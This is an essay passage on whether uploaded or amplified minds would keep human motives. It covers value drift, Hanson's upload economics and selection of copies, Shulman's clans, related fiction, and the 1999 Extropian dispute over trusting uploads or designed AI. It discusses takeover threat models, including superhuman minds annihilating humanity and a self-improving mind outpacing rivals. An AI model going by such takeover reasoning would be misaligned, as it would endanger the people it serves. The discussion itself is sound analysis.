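Bostrom also asked by what standard a mind would decide that its fundamental values needed changing. Brown answered that it would use the same standard as you or I would. He thought that anyone who reflects deeply on their values finds conflicts and ambiguities in them, and that a changing world keeps producing cases nobody has considered. He expected minds of human ability to take thousands of years to change greatly, but posthumans would live hundreds or thousands of times faster. At a thousand times human speed, 3,000 years of slow change would take three calendar years. Ordinary people could elect a government to negotiate with uploads who shared their values, and the uploads could stop sharing those values before the next election.

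Michael Lorrey proposed giving the mind a conscience that it could not edit directly, a remedy rather like Moravec's constitution. Experience would add dos and don'ts to this conscience, and all of them would vote on every decision, so new lessons could not easily override old ones. At human speed this might work quite well. But an upload who was 40 when she was scanned and now runs a thousand times faster gains another 40 years of experience in about 15 days. If she learns as much from each year of experience as before, her new lessons will by then have as many votes as the old ones.

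Lorrey and Brown also disagreed about how intelligence affects values. Lorrey expected a more intelligent machine to be more logical and therefore more predictable. Brown thought that bright, open-minded people change their minds in unpredictable ways, and that humans are somewhere in the middle. In his view, they can reverse even their deepest beliefs but seldom do, except under extreme stress or when they first encounter a powerful set of ideas. More often, the details of their beliefs change slowly.

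Brown did not find this alarming. Posthumans would not wake up one morning and decide to be psychotic, he wrote, and if they came to hold a morality we dislike, our own values would have led them there. He asked whether we have a right to expect anything more. Bostrom said we do if selection produces selfish minds that annihilate humanity and take its resources. Brown's reassurance assumes that minds change by thinking things through, but Nora came to bully frightened people because she bought a program that made her better at her job, not because her values led her to it.

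### Why people fit the argument badly

Yudkowsky objected that the human mind does not work like RatioBot, and Bostrom readily agreed. Yudkowsky thought people have innate desires, which do not change, and purposes, which they hold much like beliefs and can give up if the justification fails. He reported that his own highest purpose had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the singularity, and then to doing what is right. Bostrom had used the survival instinct as an example of something people do not try to abolish merely because evolution gave it to them, but Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to abolish his for that reason.

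Bostrom replied that ideological values are often more like people's official policies than what really drives them, since few people would accept torture and death for the values they profess. But this makes it harder for humans to preserve their goals. An upload who protects what she believes are her deepest values may be protecting her official policies, while an edit elsewhere removes what made her kind.

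Asked to name his own fundamental values, Bostrom wrote that he did not know exactly what they were, because the human mind is "far from transparent to itself". Roughly, he wanted everybody to have the chance to be healthy and happy, to live as long as they liked and to become new kinds of beings. If he had to choose, he would favour his friends, the people he loved and himself over strangers. He later added that people can easily make mistakes when they say what they would want if they could have anything. Such mistakes do little harm in conversation, but an upload who rewrote her mind to match her description of it would make those mistakes part of herself.

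People also have several goals and no fixed way to weigh them against each other. Suppose an upload values both keeping her promises and saving lives, and has promised her husband never to run copies of herself. A flood then threatens a city, and a thousand copies of her could organise the evacuation. RatioBot would look up the two outcomes on its list, but she has no list and must decide on the spot how much weight to give her promise. Bostrom allowed for this too, saying that people who discover such a conflict have to redefine their fundamental values as a weighted combination of the old ones. But her old values do not include the weights, so she cannot use them to work out which new combination would preserve them.

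Pleasure causes a different problem. *Superintelligences' motivation* (Bostrom, 1997) considers an *autopotent* mind, one with complete knowledge of itself and complete power over itself. If such a mind ultimately wanted pleasure, it would switch the pleasure on and lose interest in everything else. Bostrom concluded that a stable autopotent mind needs goals in the outside world. People usually have both kinds of goal. A man who serves meals at a homeless shelter wants others to eat, but he also enjoys feeling useful. As long as serving meals satisfies both motives, he can't tell which one makes him go. If he becomes an upload and can feel useful whenever he likes, he may or may not keep going to the shelter.

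Goal preservation therefore works best for a mind with clear, explicit goals. Bostrom thought that human-level AIs without such goals might face the same conflicts as people. A designed mind might have them, but an upload would not, at least at first. The designed mind might therefore keep its original goals longer, though they would be human goals only if its designers had managed to put them there.

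Nora, an uploaded lawyer, could improve her chances of staying human by saving a copy of herself on the first day and waking it every few years, before each round of changes, to ask whether it approved. The copy, who still hesitates when people are frightened, would notice at once what Nora had stopped noticing. But this would help only if Nora still cared what the copy thought, and she might find it slow and sentimental.

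## Competition among copies and the loss of human motives

Even if Nora had never bought the bargaining program, and every other upload guarded their motives just as carefully, uploads as a group could still become less human, because some would make more copies of themselves than others. If those who multiply fastest care little for friends or free evenings, such wants become rare even though nobody has given them up. This was the main argument of Hanson's 1994 essay. It works better when copies are perfect, since Darwinian selection needs offspring that resemble their parents.

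### Why wages would fall

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but an upload's copy is an adult who already knows the job. Hanson concluded that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies, provided somebody paid for them. He expected an upload to agree to be copied if she thought the copy would find life worth living, which takes some minimum income. As long as her trade pays more than that, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

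Suppose running an upload costs $100 a month and contract lawyers earn $5,000. Nora and Otto are both uploaded lawyers. Nora would not make a copy of herself for less than $1,000 a month, but Otto loves the work and would be content with $120. At first both make copies, and the growing supply of lawyers pushes the wage down. Nora stops when it reaches $1,000, while Otto continues until it is close to $120. By then Nora has lost most of her clients, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of Otto.

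If Otto had the market to himself, he would do better to stop early and keep the wage just below $1,000. Hanson thought a few people like Otto might be enough, as long as they could not effectively conspire to keep wages up. He also measured wages by the product, not by the hour. An upload who drafts a contract in half the time can therefore underbid Otto and still live better than he does, so competition favours talent as well as modest wants.

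Hanson expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers' jobs, because cleaning an office requires a body. Creative jobs might also last longer, because a large family of copies might think too much alike to do them well. In contract law that similarity could help, because a client who liked one Otto would know what to expect from the next.

Lenders would speed this up. Otto can put more of his wages towards repaying a loan than Nora can, so lenders would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", and might find Otto before he had thought of copying himself.

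### One upload in 1,000

Competition among copies could change a population quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 uploads, and one of them accepts subsistence pay. That upload and its copies each save enough every month to buy one more copy, so their number doubles monthly, while the other 999 uploads make no copies. After 10 months the group has 1,024 members, just over half of all uploads. After 20 months it has 1,048,576, or about 99.9 per cent, even though the other 999 still exist and want the same things as before.

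A government could tax each new copy at the full cost of making it. Two members of the line would then have to pool a month's savings to make a third, so the line would grow by 50 per cent a month instead of 100. Or the government could limit each line to ten living members. The table gives the line's share of all uploads in each case.

| Months | No restriction | Copying tax | Quota of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
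| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 76.9% | 1.0% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

With the tax, the line becomes a majority in the eighteenth month instead of the tenth. Everybody pays the same tax, so whoever wants least can still underbid the rest. The tax would stop the line growing only if it took everything its members could save. It can still help those who dislike copying if the government uses the revenue to pay them an income. Hanson recommended giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose from the change.

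The quota works much better, but only while everyone obeys it. If one of the other 999 secretly starts doubling every month, its copies will outnumber everyone else within about ten months, and all of them will have inherited the founder's willingness to break the law. Hanson objected to a ban because he thought some other country would eventually develop uploads anyway. By then computers would be cheaper, so the first uploads could multiply and speed up before anyone else could join them. He therefore expected delay to make the change more sudden and more unequal.

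The 999 could also start copying. If they doubled every two months, the cheaper line would need about 20 months to reach a majority instead of 10. To keep their share, they would have to double every month too, which in a competitive market means accepting the same pay.

### The wants that would spread

Hanson took the theory behind his forecast from economics. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences best suited to leaving descendants there. They save as though the welfare of every later generation counted as much as their own.

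Real people do not fit this model very well. Collins (2013) points out in *Natural selection and saving* that Western countries save much less than it predicts. Hanson blamed such mismatches on recent rapid change. Selection might eventually catch up, and he mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in 1,000 belonged to a group growing at that rate and everyone else's numbers stayed level, the group would need well over a century to become the majority, compared with ten months for the uploads in the illustration.

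Copying also removes one reason for impatience. A parent shares half their genes with a child and a quarter with a grandchild, so selection gives less weight to benefits that arrive a generation later. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, calculated that this should produce a long-term interest rate of about 2 per cent a year, which halves the value of a benefit with each generation. An upload's copy inherits everything, so this discount disappears. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to the Extropians list, mistakenly credited Rogers's result to Hansson and Stuart. He used it to predict a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs strictly by the laws of probability), in contrast to the impatient, risk-taking young men who dominate science fiction.

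In the 1994 essay, Hanson applied the same reasoning to particular wants, expecting selection to favour whatever gave a line of copies the highest long-term financial return. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and eventually so would those who made copies just because they liked having them around. Leisure would survive as an investment. An evening walk that improves the next day's work makes up for the time it takes, but a fortnight's fishing probably doesn't, and a line that gives up fishing can afford more copies.

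Attitudes to death would change more. Hanson imagined making a copy for a venture that might earn a lot of money but would most likely fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its brain and body. Many people would refuse to make such a copy. Others would see its end as much like being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. He expected the second attitude to spread.

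This is consistent with his risk-averse Bayesians, because their caution applies to the whole line. Suppose a line spends 1 unit on each of 100 copies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of earning 20. The line expects to get back 200 for its 100, and has only about a 2 per cent chance of losing money. Yet on average 90 of the 100 copies will fail and lose their hardware. A line that minded each of those deaths as much as most people mind their own would turn the venture down and grow more slowly.

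The desire for children, however hard to change, would be expensive for uploads to act on. A child needs years of care before earning anything, and adult copies can supply fresh perspectives more cheaply. People presumably evolved this desire because it led to descendants, but an upload who spent her savings on a baby would leave fewer descendants than one who spent them on copies.

### Workaholics who still fall in love

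Hanson's later work made these people sound more familiar. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that uploads would fall in love, argue and gossip like anyone else. They would still be an unusual sample, since companies would copy the smartest and most conscientious workers. He also described a plumber whose life seems easy. Each morning a company makes 1,000 copies of him, and each does a two-hour job. Then all but one of them end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off.

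The plumber remembers working two hours a day, but the copies together work 2,000 hours. If the survivor then has 14 waking hours to himself, plumbing takes up more than 99 per cent of the copies' combined waking time. The plumber still loves leisure, but this costs his employer almost nothing because only the surviving copy gets any.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", and expects most of the wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. These ems would be as exceptional as billionaires or Olympic gold medallists, and might work 12 hours of each day as they experienced it. He also expects them to be married, religious and agreeable more often than people today. He thinks brains are so complicated that the ems' makers are unlikely to remove any major human capacity. Inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting are more likely to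 weaken, while the features that support social life should last longest.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked Hanson's book, but in his Slate Star Codex review he did not think humanity would survive the competition it describes. He expected uploads to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". The economist Bryan Caplan thought companies wouldn't need drugs. On Econlib (2016), he asked why they would not copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In that case, he argued, Hanson could not predict uploads' behaviour from that of ordinary people. Caplan found the prospect reassuring, because such docile uploads would not threaten anyone.

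Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that workers who take breaks get more done and that a wandering mind finds problems and opportunities a focused one misses. He wrote that people who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate relationships, which love and sex help maintain. He argued that human habits exist because they once helped people compete, so it makes more sense to adapt them than to start again. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, was the sort of person an upload economy would want to copy.

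This argument is persuasive about breaks and daydreaming, at least while uploads do work that nobody can fully specify in advance, but love is less secure. If two partners work well together because they love each other, their love survives the competition only until somebody finds a more efficient way to make colleagues cooperate. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that such a discovery would be very valuable, because a company that slightly improved a single upload could sell copies of it to a whole industry. Hanson offered no assurances about the long term.

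Nor would affection among colleagues necessarily extend to ordinary people. In the book, Hanson expects uploads to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect.

### Whether the result would be worth having

Hanson did not think falling wages made the outcome bad, since total wealth would rise. In 1994 he compared uploads who make many poor copies to parents who choose the expense of children over a rich life without them. The book's measure is how many creatures find their lives worth living, and by that measure a world with trillions of uploads does very well.

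Hanson has applied this standard quite consistently. When Caplan asked him to score possible futures, he gave 2 to extinction and 5 to a civilisation that reaches the upload stage. If biological humans died out a year later, he lowered the 5 only to 4.9. Caplan objected, in a second post on Econlib, that this treats imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. The safety of ordinary people adds little to Hanson's score, which matters to anyone who wants uploads to inherit human motives so that ordinary people will be safe.

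Nick Bostrom was much more pessimistic about competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). According to Shulman's summary, he warned that unrestrained competition among uploads could remove most happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) describes one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which people learn to hand over all their thinking to outside programs that are not conscious. Moravec's upload had replaced her own mental processes in much the same way. People who refuse can keep their minds unchanged and still become a negligible minority of the population.

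If Bostrom is right, the trillions of lives that Hanson considers worthwhile may involve no conscious experience. The two disagree partly about what competition rewards. Hanson's case is strongest if enjoyment helps people work, and he notes that productive people today tend to be happier. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) left that question open but warned readers against judging by how they would feel if they had to work constantly. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the same part of the book, mentions some reasons for hope, including that companies would probably choose people who like work and that uploads would not suffer injuries.

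Asking the uploads would not settle the question, even if they answered honestly. Hanson predicted that most would value life "even when life is hard or short", but competition would have selected them for that attitude, just as a survey taken at a marathon would overstate how many people enjoy running.

### Clans that could end the competition

Uploads might try to stop the competition themselves. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book of the same name, notes that his uploads have some power to restrain wage competition, though less than they want, and asks whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. The difference matters for human motives because an upload earning 50 per cent above subsistence can spend a third of her income on friends, music or anything else that brings no return, while one earning 1 per cent above can spend only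 about a hundredth.

In 2010 Shulman argued that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Human workers are at their best for only part of the day. A group of copies could save one member's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output several-fold for tasks of less than an hour. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group price the others out. An upload who insisted on surviving would be at a disadvantage in this market, although den Otter had called survival the prerequisite for everything else.

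Some people might already accept these terms. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A soldier who would die once for her country might be willing to die millions of times if other copies carried on with her life.

The same loyalty could help clans restrain themselves. A clan whose members share aims can limit its own numbers without courts or police. Two clans that distrust each other could send joint teams to inspect both territories, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they took no secrets home. Shulman thought such agreements might eventually combine into a single world authority strong enough to stop the competition before it removed everything people value, but he also saw that this authority could be a permanent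 tyranny.

The agreement might come too late, because the clans that made it would be the ones that had done best in the competition so far, and they might already have lost the motives it was supposed to protect. Shulman therefore recommended choosing, testing and cultivating the first uploads with great care.

Hanson doubted that clans would become so united. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that copies who do different jobs learn different things, and what they have learned may be hard to merge. A clan that keeps returning to one saved version may get a worker who is decent at everything and second-best at each job. He thought contracts could achieve most of the same gains, since an upload can agree, before being copied, that a copy's life will end when it can no longer support itself. If Hanson is right, uploads can remain more concerned for themselves, as humans are,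 but they would also find it harder to agree on a worldwide limit to copying.

### Hanson's later worry about drift

In recent years Hanson has worried more about selection being too weak, a problem he calls *cultural drift*. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* explains his view that the world's cultures have become less varied, change faster and face less selection pressure than they used to, so their values can drift in harmful directions. In 1994 he had treated Europe's shrinking populations as a temporary aberration. He now looks for ways to make culture adaptive again, and in *The End of Culture*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers governments run for profit.

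In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that capitalism acting on AIs could also end cultural drift, by driving cultural evolution strongly enough. He thinks people could block this by loving AIs enough to protect them from the market, or by fearing them enough to tie them to human culture by law. He would prefer people to regard AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". In a comment on the same blog that appears to be his, he is a bit more optimistic about solving the problem if human-level AI or uploads arrive before the present civilisation falls.

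Hanson once expected this process to weed out human motives, but he now sees it as a possible remedy for cultural decline. One reader asked why anybody would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether". Hanson would mind that outcome less than most people would, judging by the scores he gave Caplan.

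## Fiction about uploaded and amplified minds

Some of the people who argued about uploads and amplified humans also wrote novels about them, and others cited those novels. When Hanson described in 1994 how researchers might take a brain apart and model it, his two references were a technical report and a novel by Charles Platt, the journalist who later interviewed Moravec. A novel is not evidence of what an upload would want, because the author decides that. But a novelist has to follow a particular mind from day to day after it changes, which the essays rarely did.

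### The story Campbell turned down

Vinge learned early how hard it is to write about such a mind. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man to have his brain linked directly to a computer, after experiments on chimpanzees. As Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), his younger sister thought it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee. He made the chimpanzee the hero and saved the man for a sequel. John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the story, "Bookworm, Run!", and published it in March 1966.

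The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, shares his thinking with a computer. He can also read every secret the US government holds, because nobody has cut a temporary connection. In under six hours he escapes from the most secure base in the country and deduces the existence of a spy ring that the army has overlooked. Yet he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. He runs away because he fears punishment, and packs his favourite books and a pair of red and orange shorts. When he gets too far from the computer, he loses his intelligence but still wants to escape, because his fear did not come from the computer, which supplied facts and cleverness.

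The general in charge, who has always opposed the project, asks its inventor who should receive godhood first. He warns that the slightest instability in that person could mean "the death or domestication of the entire human race". Then he learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog, and he decides he has to go ahead. Vinge's 1993 essay makes much the same points about a sinister elite and the futility of a ban. In 2001 he said that his outlook in the 1960s came from ideas that Licklider, Ashby and Good had spread.

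Vinge never wrote the sequel. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a catchier version, found on the web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, Campbell is responding to a proposed story and adds that he can't write it himself. Vinge's own account is better evidence, though he was recalling the letter at least thirty years later.

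Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. By 1993, he thought the problem had spread to anyone who wrote seriously about the future. Writers could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" getting closer.

Campbell's objection applies most clearly to thinking, since writers can't give a character ideas cleverer than any they could have themselves. Motives may be easier to write. Most people could never find a chess champion's moves, but they understand that he wants to win. However, the dispute is about whether a superhuman mind would still have wants that people can understand, and a writer who needs a hero has to assume that it would.

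### Amplified people with power

Vinge came closer to the forbidden story in *True Names*, a 1981 novella. Roger Pollack belongs to a group of hackers who experience the world's computer network as a fantasy landscape, where they call themselves warlocks and hide their real names. Government agents discover Pollack's and force him to help them find the Mailman, a figure who seems to be taking over. To defeat the Mailman, Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, seize more and more of the world's computers, until they can watch events all over the planet at once. After their victory they are tempted to keep this power, but they give it up.

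Pollack and Erythrina can notice and do more than before, but they keep their friendship, their caution and their enjoyment of power. Nobody could punish them for keeping their new power, so they give it up mainly out of conscience, though it probably helps that there are two of them.

At the end, Erythrina turns out to be a frail old woman, and the Mailman turns out to be a security program the government abandoned. She has been gradually transferring her personality into what remains of the program so that she will outlive her body. Pollack's best reason for trusting the result is that he has seen her give up enormous power. That is good evidence about the woman, but the mind that survives her will be partly the program.

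Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is narrated by an amplified man, Leon Greco. After he nearly drowns under ice, doctors repair his brain with a drug called hormone K, which also raises his intelligence with each dose. In *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, a critic observes that Greco "never says a thing that Chiang could not have". Although Greco narrates the whole story, Chiang leaves out his amplified thinking. Greco mentions his work in number theory and an extraordinary poem, but readers see neither. When he meets Reynolds, another man who has taken the drug, each conveys a theory of society in a handful of words, which Chiang does not print.

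Greco wants beautiful knowledge and plans to release inventions so that the rest of humanity will build the technology he needs to keep growing. Reynolds wants to improve the world and intends to control people to do it. He would amplify a few helpers and deal with any who became a threat. The same drug enhanced both men, so their different aims probably come from who they were before. The critic finds Greco's arrogance already present at college, where he thought his professors had nothing to teach him. Greco also reports many emotions that no ordinary human has, but ambition drives the plot.

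If a thousand people had taken the drug, they might have kept one another in check. With only two, each can hope to win by striking first. Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain, and Reynolds destroys Greco's mind with a single word. Although his own ambition has led to his death, Greco concedes at the end that Reynolds is fit to rule, because ordinary ideas of greed and ambition do not apply to an enhanced mind.

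### The unwilling copy and the frightened neighbours

The novel that Hanson cited, Platt's *The Silicon Man* (1991), is set in California in 2030. James Bayley, an FBI agent, is uploaded to a computer against his will, while his wife Yumi investigates the car crash that supposedly killed him. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Silicon Man & Protektor*, Bayley has been looking into LifeScan, a military project to create artificial intelligence, where scientists are secretly working on something far more ambitious and will kill to protect it. The scientists make minds by scanning brains neuron by neuron.

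Bayley has lost his body and has to work out who and what he now is, but he still loves his wife and will never hold her again. If copying works as Hanson argued, a copy of a happily married man might well be like this, with all the motives he had on the day of the scan but no way to act on some of the most important ones. Motives that survive copying can therefore make an upload miserable without making him dangerous. The dangerous people in the novel are the scientists, who control the machine and are ready to kill before anyone has altered their minds.

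The book appealed to readers with politics like those of many Extropians. Burns (1991), reviewing it for a libertarian newsletter, proposed it for the Prometheus Award, a prize for libertarian science fiction, and recommended it to anyone "in need of an ideology adjustment".

The narrator of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), Ellen May Ngwethu, does not believe that a mind running on a computer is a person. Long before the story begins, some people uploaded themselves and settled at Jupiter, where they ran so fast that ordinary people call them the "fast folk". Many went mad. Computer viruses from Jupiter have made electronic computers too risky elsewhere, so people closer to the Sun use mechanical ones. Ngwethu belongs to a force that guards the rest of the solar system and has a plan to bombard Jupiter with comets.

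Speed and self-modification have made the fast folk hard for outsiders to understand, but Ellen's motives are familiar. Loyalty to her own side and fear of a stronger one are enough to make her consider killing a whole population. The two groups live apart and know each other mainly as threats, which is roughly the situation Hanson hoped to avoid by having uploads live and work among ordinary people. Uploads would have reason to worry about the human motives of people who never uploaded.

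### The man who made table legs

Greg Egan went further into self-editing than any of these writers. The uploads in his *Permutation City* (1994), called Copies, run more slowly than ordinary people. According to Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000), even the richest run 17 times slower, and poor ones run slower still.

A Copy called Peer, formerly a man named David Hawthorne, belongs to a movement whose members reject the outside world and everything human they have inherited. He later moves to a simulated universe where he expects to live forever. To fill the time, he has a program called an *exoself* give him a new passion at random intervals. He has spent 67 years studying the brain, written more than 300 comic operas and contributed new results to group theory. In a scene in his workshop, he has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.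 He now prefers thinking about table legs to thinking about the other inhabitants, who once interested him.

Peer can still be absorbed and satisfied as a human can, but almost nothing determines what will absorb him next. Suppose his exoself draws at random from 1,000 passions, ten of which involve other people, and each lasts 67 years. After losing interest in his friends, through no fault of theirs, he would on average go about 6,600 years before he cared about anybody again. Moravec's upload rewrote herself to compete for a living, but Peer has no competitors and rewrites himself to fill eternity.

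Yudkowsky later called the passage "utterly horrifying" in *Complex Novelty*, an essay on whether people would run out of worthwhile things to do. He granted that learning uses up fun, because nobody can rediscover what they learned from their first Rubik's Cube. But learning also lets people solve problems that were once impossible for them. He thought a growing mind would probably find new challenges faster than it exhausted the old ones, so it would never have to resort to making table legs.

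One reader replied that Peer had not run out of challenges, and that the exoself happened to pick an easy task after several hard ones. The text supports this reading, since the exoself imposes each vocation at random. Yudkowsky's argument might have persuaded Peer never to install the exoself, but once the program is running, a larger supply of interesting problems doesn't help Peer because he no longer chooses among them.

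Another Copy in the novel, the banker Thomas Riemann, has the opposite problem. He relives a crime again and again, each time cutting a mark into a simulated body that always heals. He keeps his guilt even though Copies can edit their minds. The same technology leaves one man with hardly any lasting attachments and another with a guilt he can't escape, and someone who knew only what the technology can do could not have predicted either outcome.

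Paul Durham, who creates the simulated universe, tires of it after living 25 lives and remakes himself. Maria, the Copy of a programmer he once hired, wonders how much of the man she knew is left, or whether he has died and been replaced by a "software child" that merely inherited his memories. More had argued that memories matter much less to survival than values do, and on his theory Maria would be right to worry if Durham passed on only his memories.

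In *Diaspora* (1997), Egan gave his characters a way to keep their values from drifting. Many of them are software, including Yatima, a main character who never had parents or a human body. They can run an *outlook*, a program with no mind of its own that monitors its user's thoughts and adjusts them to maintain a chosen set of values. It keeps a messy mind's values stable, as the fixed list did for RatioBot in Bostrom's example.

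An outlook preserves whatever its user wanted on the day she chose it. Suppose a widow who can't bear her grief chooses an outlook of serene detachment and promises herself that she'll review it after a year. When the year is up, the outlook still shapes her judgment, so she sees nothing wrong with detachment and renews it.

### Powers, infomorphs and nerds

Readers adopted terms as well as ideas from these books. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divided the galaxy into zones that limit how intelligent anything in them can become. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where superhuman minds cannot work. Farther out is the Beyond, and farthest out is the Transcend, where superhuman minds called Powers live. The zones let Vinge get around his opaque wall by writing about spaceships and understandable people in the nearer zones and keeping the Powers mostly offstage, as he had learned to do from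 Campbell's letter.

People on the Extropians list began to call any superhuman mind a "Power" and to say that a mind "transcends" when it becomes one. They used these words when arguing about whether an uploaded person or a designed mind should transcend first. The words had some of the assumptions of Vinge's novel built in. His Powers can develop from any sort of mind, and they usually soon lose interest in lesser beings. Calling an uploaded schoolteacher a Power therefore makes it sound as though her years of teaching no longer matter.

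Platt's novel provided the word *infomorph* for a mind that exists as information. The critic Mark Dery, in *Escape Velocity*, asked who hasn't dreamed of flying through cyberspace as one of Platt's infomorphs, but warned that post-humanism was still "an altogether science-fictional notion". Sceptics got the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" from a MacLeod character who dismisses the singularity. In his conference notes, Vinge (2005) illustrated a takeoff lasting hours with Greg Bear's "Blood Music" and one lasting years with Charles Stross's *Accelerando*.

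### Coherent, likely and readable

A story can show that a gradual change in motives makes sense. Egan describes the steps by which a sane man could come to care about nothing but table legs, without an accident or an enemy, and a bored immortal might agree to each one. If Egan hasn't skipped a step, the story is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a change is inconceivable.

No story can show how likely the path is. Suppose a plot has eight turns, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot has only about a 17 per cent chance (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), even though every turn seems likely. Adding a ninth convincing turn may make the story easier to believe while making it less likely to come true.

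Fiction also gives a biased sample of minds. Most readers want characters they can understand, so writers give characters motives that readers share. A critic for Reactor, a science fiction magazine, re-reads Egan's *Permutation City* "to hang out with the characters". The novel's four viewpoint characters are all humans or Copies of humans. The book also contains insect-like creatures that think in swarms, and Farnell quotes its warning against judging them by human standards, but no swarm gets a viewpoint.

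Suppose minds could develop in 100 ways, and readers could follow only ten of them. Someone who read fifty novels would encounter only those ten and might conclude that minds usually stay fairly human as they grow. The novels would leave out the other ninety because, as Campbell told Vinge, nobody can write them.

Stories also need conflict, so fiction probably exaggerates how dangerous these minds would be. Vinge noted that sudden takeoffs make for many fun stories, but probably few that anyone would want to be part of. Few people would buy a novel about an uploaded accountant who stays fond of her children and keeps honest books for 300 years, though such a life is at least as conceivable as Ellen's war with Jupiter.

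## The 1999 dispute over trusting an uploaded person or a designed mind

Doubts about uploads settle little without a comparison to designed minds, because an uploaded person with a weak conscience might still be better to live alongside than a designed mind with none. Vinge had leaned towards a mind built from scratch, but only in passing. From March 1999 to March 2000, Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about the comparison at length on the Extropians list. Den Otter wanted above all to survive, and Yudkowsky was planning a self-improving AI called Elisson. Both expected superhuman minds to see ordinary people as something like insects, but they disagreed about which kind of mind people should risk creating first.

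### Den Otter's plan to upload many people at once

In March 1999, den Otter wrote that any superhuman mind except your own is an unacceptable threat, because you cannot predict it and are completely at its mercy. He preferred no singularity to one run by "posthuman Gods", whether they had started as people or programs. Michael Lorrey answered that somebody has to upload first, and suggested testing candidates with lie detectors and making them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only bad liars. He added that even the most altruistic person could easily become genocidal after such a change.

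Den Otter therefore proposed that a group should pool its money and knowledge and upload at the same moment, so that nobody got ahead. He saw no point in scanning a brain and running a copy, since the original person would gain nothing from it. He preferred to replace the brain gradually with implants, tested first on animals and then on human volunteers. For the volunteers, he suggested keen gamers who did not quite understand what they were signing up for, even though they might later have the rest of humanity in their care.

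In July den Otter explained why people outside the group should welcome the plan. His argument survives as a quotation in Yudkowsky's reply. He argued that if the uploaded people kept the key parts of their personalities, the "fanatical altruists" among them would protect ordinary humans, and the selfish ones would compromise rather than risk a lethal fight. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, he said, humanity would be no worse off than with AI.

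This argument is clever because it requires only a chance that human motives will last. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of sparing humanity, and uploads who keep their personalities have a 60 per cent chance. If personalities have a 20 per cent chance of surviving, humanity's chance with uploads is (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 20 per cent, twice its chance with AI. If personalities never survive, it drops to 10 per cent, the same as with AI. On these assumptions, trying uploads first cannot lower humanity's chance of being spared.

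But the altruists can protect people only if no selfish member gets far ahead of them. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless, because a mind that improves itself also gets better at improving itself. Suppose each improvement takes 100 hours of thinking at the original speed and doubles the mind's speed, so that the second takes 50 hours and the third 25. After 199 hours, an upload that started ten hours before the others is running at 128 times its original speed, while the others have reached only 16 times theirs. Yudkowsky put the chance that superhuman minds could permanently deter one another from attacking at 20 to 40 per cent, but he saw no way for a group in a basement laboratory to reach that point together.

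Max More was less pessimistic about such minds. He wrote that even ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter answered that once a mind is powerful enough, competitors do it more harm than good. If so, his selfish uploads would compromise with the altruists only until they could safely get rid of them.

### Yudkowsky's case against uploading first

Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that uploaded people would change beyond recognition, and he suspected they would then be worse than an AI. He wrote that human minds are "too goddamn messy" and not designed for changes to their architecture, so an upload who tried to improve herself ran a far higher risk of going insane.

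In March 2000, he gave an example from neurology. Some people with damage to the right side of the brain have a paralysed left arm and don't know it. They explain away their failure to move it and get angry if anyone contradicts them. An upload might damage herself in the same way and feel fine. Den Otter had sensibly proposed testing changes on slow copies of himself, but whoever judged the copies would still have to be sane. Brain damage is a poor model of a planned improvement, and an upload could ask friends to check on her, but the example is a good reason not to rely on her own report.

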